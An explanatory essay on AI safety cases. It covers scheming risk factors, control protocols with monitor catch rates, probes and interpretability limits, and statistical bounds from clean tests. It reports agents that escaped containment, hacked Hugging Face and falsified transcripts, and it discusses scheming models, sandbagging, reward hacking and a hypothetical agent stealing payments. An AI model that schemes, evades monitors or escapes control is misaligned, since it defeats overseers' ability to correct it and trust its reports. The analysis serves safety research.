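Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds and compare them to reasons why someone won't steal a diamond: the person is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is not a thief (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches that the diamond is secure (deference). They expect developers to rely on inability first, and expect this argument to stop working as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

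Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply similar arguments to scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

If the three factors have the invented values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the risk is their product, 0.001, and halving any factor halves the risk. Inability arguments lower the first or last factor, control measures lower the last, and evidence about the model's goals lowers the middle one. Balesni and colleagues think a safety case can't rely mainly on the middle factor, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong argument that a model is aligned, or whether one can be made.

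In one imaginary case, an AI agent prepares training data for other models and might secretly replace payment addresses with its own. The agent has some ability to hide its scheming, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to scheme. When instructed to try the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to do harm either. The developer must therefore rely on control, in which a second model checks the agent's work, and use evidence about the agent's goals as support.

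Monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch scheming only if the model has to write its plans down. Probes might detect scheming that happens entirely within the model's activations. They might also reveal whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so even an argument that the model lacks those abilities may come to depend on them. In 2024, neither group thought interpretability methods were ready. Clymer and colleagues judged them too coarse to justify safety conservatively, and noted that no experiment had definitively located a model's beliefs.

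### What developers used it for in 2026

The gap in monitoring has since become more pressing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the system card's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

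In the update Anthropic published on December 3, Lindsey gives this as one reason the company's interpretability team changed what it works on. The team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its goals include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behavior and explaining them to the public. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it could measure progress.

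Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2 fit these goals. In both, interpretability helped people find or explain a problem, which it can do even when it is partly wrong. If an explanation leads engineers to faulty training examples, as it did for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the examples themselves are the evidence, so errors in the explanation hardly matter. The same tools would have to be far better to show that a model has no problem.

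Some investigations went ahead without interpretability tools. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when they got out of the isolated environments meant to contain them and hacked into Hugging Face. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI's 51-page report, and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. It could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry also blames the immaturity of the tools, which Nanda and colleagues had said struggle with long tasks in complex environments. Since even good tools need access to the model, a safety case that counts on finding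 the cause of an incident should require the developer to keep the model available to investigators.

### How medicine uses explanations

Hospitals already face a version of this problem. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Accuracy tests work well for verification, but validation is harder because often nobody has written down what a learned model should do. Developers instead compare the model with doctors, who differ from one another and vary from day to day.

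Explanations can help with validation. For example, clinicians can use them to check whether a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator relies on sensible clinical factors. Jia and colleagues, who study such a model, conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

A model can make accurate predictions and still be dangerous to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in a 2015 paper that hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The prediction was right for the patients in the data, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have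 put people with asthma in danger. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Doctors recognized the bad rule because they could read it and already knew that asthma is dangerous. Engineers mostly lack that kind of background knowledge about language models. An engineer who reads that the dealer's model "represents the buyer as gullible" cannot look up whether honest models do that too.

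### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a developer asks the dealer's model 3,000 questions about crashes and every answer is correct. If the true failure rate is *p*, then *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

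After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If buyers ask 10 million questions, the developer can't rule out 10,000 false answers, though the real number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million tests with no failures.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 questions are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, there are only 100 tests and the bound is 3 percent.

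Failures rarer than the bound can still do a lot of damage. Clymer and colleagues call rare, catastrophic failures "black swans", and Balesni and colleagues describe how a scheming model could produce them on purpose. It could act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. If each of 3,000 tests were a good opportunity, the model would commit no harmful act in any of them 74 percent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰), and 10 million good opportunities in real use would lead to about 1,000 harmful acts.

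All of this assumes that the questions in use resemble the test questions. Suppose the model always fails on cars with foreign service records, and one in 10,000 of last year's buyers asked about such a car. A sample of 3,000 questions from last year would probably contain none. Then the dealer opens a branch near the border, where 5 percent of the cars have foreign records. The failure rate there is at least 5 percent, fifty times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly.

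A developer can stretch the bound a little without knowing anything about the model. Divide the questions into groups, and let *t* be a group's share of the tests and *q* its share of real use. If *q* is at most *k* times *t* for every group, and the questions within each group stay the same, then

failure rate in use ≤ *k* × 3/*n*

So if no group becomes more than twice as common, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But if a group could not have appeared in the tests, *t* is zero and the formula gives no bound.

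Clymer and colleagues recommend widening a system's use in small steps and watching the failure rate at each step, which in effect keeps *k* small. This works for failures that become more common gradually, but it would not reveal a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do lasting harm. They also recommend redundancy, so that several models would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. Redundancy only helps if the models don't share a weakness or cooperate.

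To go further, the developer needs a reason to think the model will handle new questions the way it handled the old ones. Any such reason is a claim about how the model works. Researchers disagree about whether a person must be able to read that claim.

### A monitor only has to work

A safety case could rely on a probe without establishing what its direction represents. Doctors used general anesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they cause unconsciousness, relying on experience of which doses were safe for which patients. Similarly, if a probe detects 95 of every 100 lies about crashes, that rate is the same whether its direction represents deceit, guilt or a mismatch with the service record.

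Labels also have a poor record when researchers have checked them. Among the best-scoring labels for GPT-2's neurons, only 64 percent of the strings that fit a label activated its neuron. A wrong label can do more harm in a safety case than no label, because readers will assume the evidence covers everything the label describes.

Control arguments suit this position well. The developer assumes that the model will try to do harm, and a red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how it might go about it. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who shuts down every copy of the model after catching one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

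P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If monitors catch 90 percent of simulated attempts, 2 percent succeed and the other 8 percent fail unnoticed, a model that keeps trying has a 2.2 percent chance of succeeding before monitors catch it. This estimate doesn't require knowing what the model was thinking. It is too low if the model learns from attempts that fail unnoticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model some practice attempts before measuring.

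Nanda's team applies much the same standard to research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for grounding interpretability work in proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A method that explains a network elegantly but doesn't help with any such task would then have little value.

The red team has to think of the right attacks, but Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better at evading controls than the model is. The simulated tasks must also resemble the real dangers closely enough in the ways that matter, and judging whether they do already requires an inference beyond the measurements.

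### Deciding which situations count as the same

The strongest case for labels is that developers need a description of what a probe detects before they can work out which untested situations their results might cover, or which new test would be most informative. Suppose a probe has caught a car dealer's model lying about crashes, and the dealer now wants the model to sell loans as well. The developer could test the probe on lies about loans, but the same problem would return with insurance and other later products. If the probe responds to deceit, the old results are relevant to all of these. If it responds to a mismatch between the model's statement and a document in the prompt, they are relevant only when there is a document, and the probe would miss a false promise about next month's interest rate. The crash tests would have given the same numbers in both cases, so they can't show which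 description is right.

A verbal label can group cases badly. One well-known deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt, but was close to chance on lies that models had learned in training. The shared label "lies" was a poor reason to expect similar performance on both. A label is therefore a hypothesis about which cases belong together, and the evidence for it still has to come from testing predictions.

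A safety case based on behavioral predictions might need to describe only the inputs they cover, such as "questions in English about a car whose full service record is in the prompt", without labeling anything inside the model. This may be enough for a single dealership, but it is much less promising for a general assistant, because nobody can list what its users will ask, and inputs that look alike to people may activate different mechanisms.

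The other argument for labels is that outsiders must be able to contest a safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* lists contestability and accident investigation among the reasons safety-critical fields want interpretable systems. Ward adds that developers mostly need to understand the model as a whole, while someone affected by a decision needs to know what led to it.

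A critic who has never used the model can challenge the claim that a probe detects deceit. If the developer claims only that a weighted sum of 4,000 numbers exceeds 0.3 on certain files, the critic can challenge very little without the files and the model. The buyer of the hatchback is even worse off, because a weighted sum is no use in a complaint.

A regulator can't verify a label just by reading it. An NLA that learned from deliberately false descriptions still reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, about as good as one that learned from honest guesses. If the developer's evidence is the sentence "the assistant is reporting the record accurately", a regulator can dispute it, but also needs the power to demand an experiment that would show whether it is true.

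### Explanations that no person has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has pursued a third possibility. It wants formal explanations of a model's behavior that a computer could check and use even if no person could understand them.

A mathematical proof would be one such explanation, but it is probably unrealistic to expect proofs about large networks. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes a weaker standard, the heuristic explanation, which estimates a quantity by presuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

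Suppose the dealer's model gives a dangerous answer only when two internal conditions, A and B, hold at once, and each holds on one question in 1,000. If they are unrelated, they coincide on one question in a million. In 3,000 tests, each would occur about three times and the two would almost certainly never coincide, so the tests alone would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the rate of dangerous answers. The estimate from the model's structure is a thousand times lower, but it could be badly wrong if A and B are related. If researchers analyze the weights and find that both conditions respond to scanned documents, A and B may nearly always coincide, and the estimate rises toward one in 1,000. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation is always open to this kind of revision.

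ARC hopes for an algorithm that can find such explanations and turn them into estimates. An explanation might be about as long as the list of the model's weights and no easier to read.

One proposed use is mechanistic anomaly detection. The developer first collects trusted cases, such as 1,000 cars that mechanics have inspected and that the model correctly said had not crashed. An algorithm then finds an explanation for these answers. In English, the explanation might be "the model read the record, and the record lists no crash", but nobody has to translate it. When the model gives the same answer about another car, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If the record had no influence on the answer, the explanation fails and the developer gets an alarm. The developer doesn't need to have seen this kind of lie before or have a name for it, which is a great advantage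 over a probe trained on examples.

The approach still requires some human judgment. An unusual mechanism can be harmless, so the first car with an electronic record might also set off the alarm. Someone then has to decide which anomalies matter, and would probably want a description to do so. The approach could also miss lies. If the model answered correctly about the trusted cars because it says whatever it can get away with, a later lie could have the same explanation as those answers and raise no alarm.

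So far, the evidence comes from small models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which doesn't require any explanation of the model. Importance sampling oversamples inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling.

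### Matching evidence to claims

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A monitor works | Detection and false-alarm rates on the inputs it will meet, including attempts to evade it | A kind of input missing from the tests |
| A behavior has this cause | An intervention with a result that researchers predicted in advance, plus controls | A different cause that would give the same result |
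| No hidden objective exists | A search that is known to find nearly every kind of hidden objective | An objective of a kind the search can't find |

Claims about monitors are the easiest to support. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A developer citing such a probe would need its error rates for the intended use. By the 3/*n* bound, a probe that has caught 60 out of 60 cheating attempts may still miss up to about 5 percent of such attempts. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the model, since the signal might move.

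A claim about a cause needs fewer cases but requires an intervention. When researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probability of "Sacramento" rose to 97 percent, which is strong evidence about that one sentence. Safety cases usually use causal claims to show that a repair will last. If half-translated training examples made a model answer in Russian, removing them and retraining should stop the Russian answers, even on untested prompts. Such a claim needs a description of the cause, because engineers have to know what to remove.

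A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge can look well supported when it is false. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then check that it does badly on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Low test scores show that a model no longer gives the answers, but not that it no longer has the information.

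Neel Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that today's tools capture only part of what a model computes, and that nobody knows what is in the rest. Researchers who find no sign of deception therefore can't tell whether there is none or whether their tools missed it. A model may also spread a mechanism over many components, so that ablating one changes little. Nanda concludes that no current approach, including studying a model's outputs, is likely to be highly reliable, but he still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of defense among several.

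Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and wants that probability to fall to 0.1 percent if a search finds nothing. The search can then miss only about 0.9 percent of hidden objectives, even if it never raises a false alarm. A search with the 85 percent miss rate of the NLA-assisted auditing agents would lower the probability only to 8.6 percent.

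To show that a search is good enough, researchers would need about 330 models with independently chosen hidden objectives, by the 3/*n* rule, and the search would have to succeed on every one. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of trial a testbed and rate it among the most promising arguments for trustworthiness. But the bound would again hold only for the tested distribution, which consists of objectives that researchers know how to plant. Nobody can draw a random sample of the objectives that arise naturally and stay hidden. Those that researchers have already caught are a poor substitute, because existing methods can find them.

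Behavioral tests don't fill this gap. In a honeypot test, researchers give a model a tempting chance to misbehave and see whether it does. Balesni and colleagues list three reasons a scheming model might not: it might think the opportunity is fake, think it is real but too risky, or act on only a tiny share of good opportunities. An NLA found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 percent of runs of one coding evaluation. Even a perfect measure of such suspicion would address only the first reason.

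A developer can instead make a smaller claim, such as "This search finds at least 90 percent of objectives that a model has learned from documents, and it found none here." Researchers can test this claim by planting such objectives, and finding all of 30 would be about enough. The model could still have other kinds of objectives, so the safety case would have to address the last factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula by showing that a model with such an objective couldn't do serious harm under the developer's controls.
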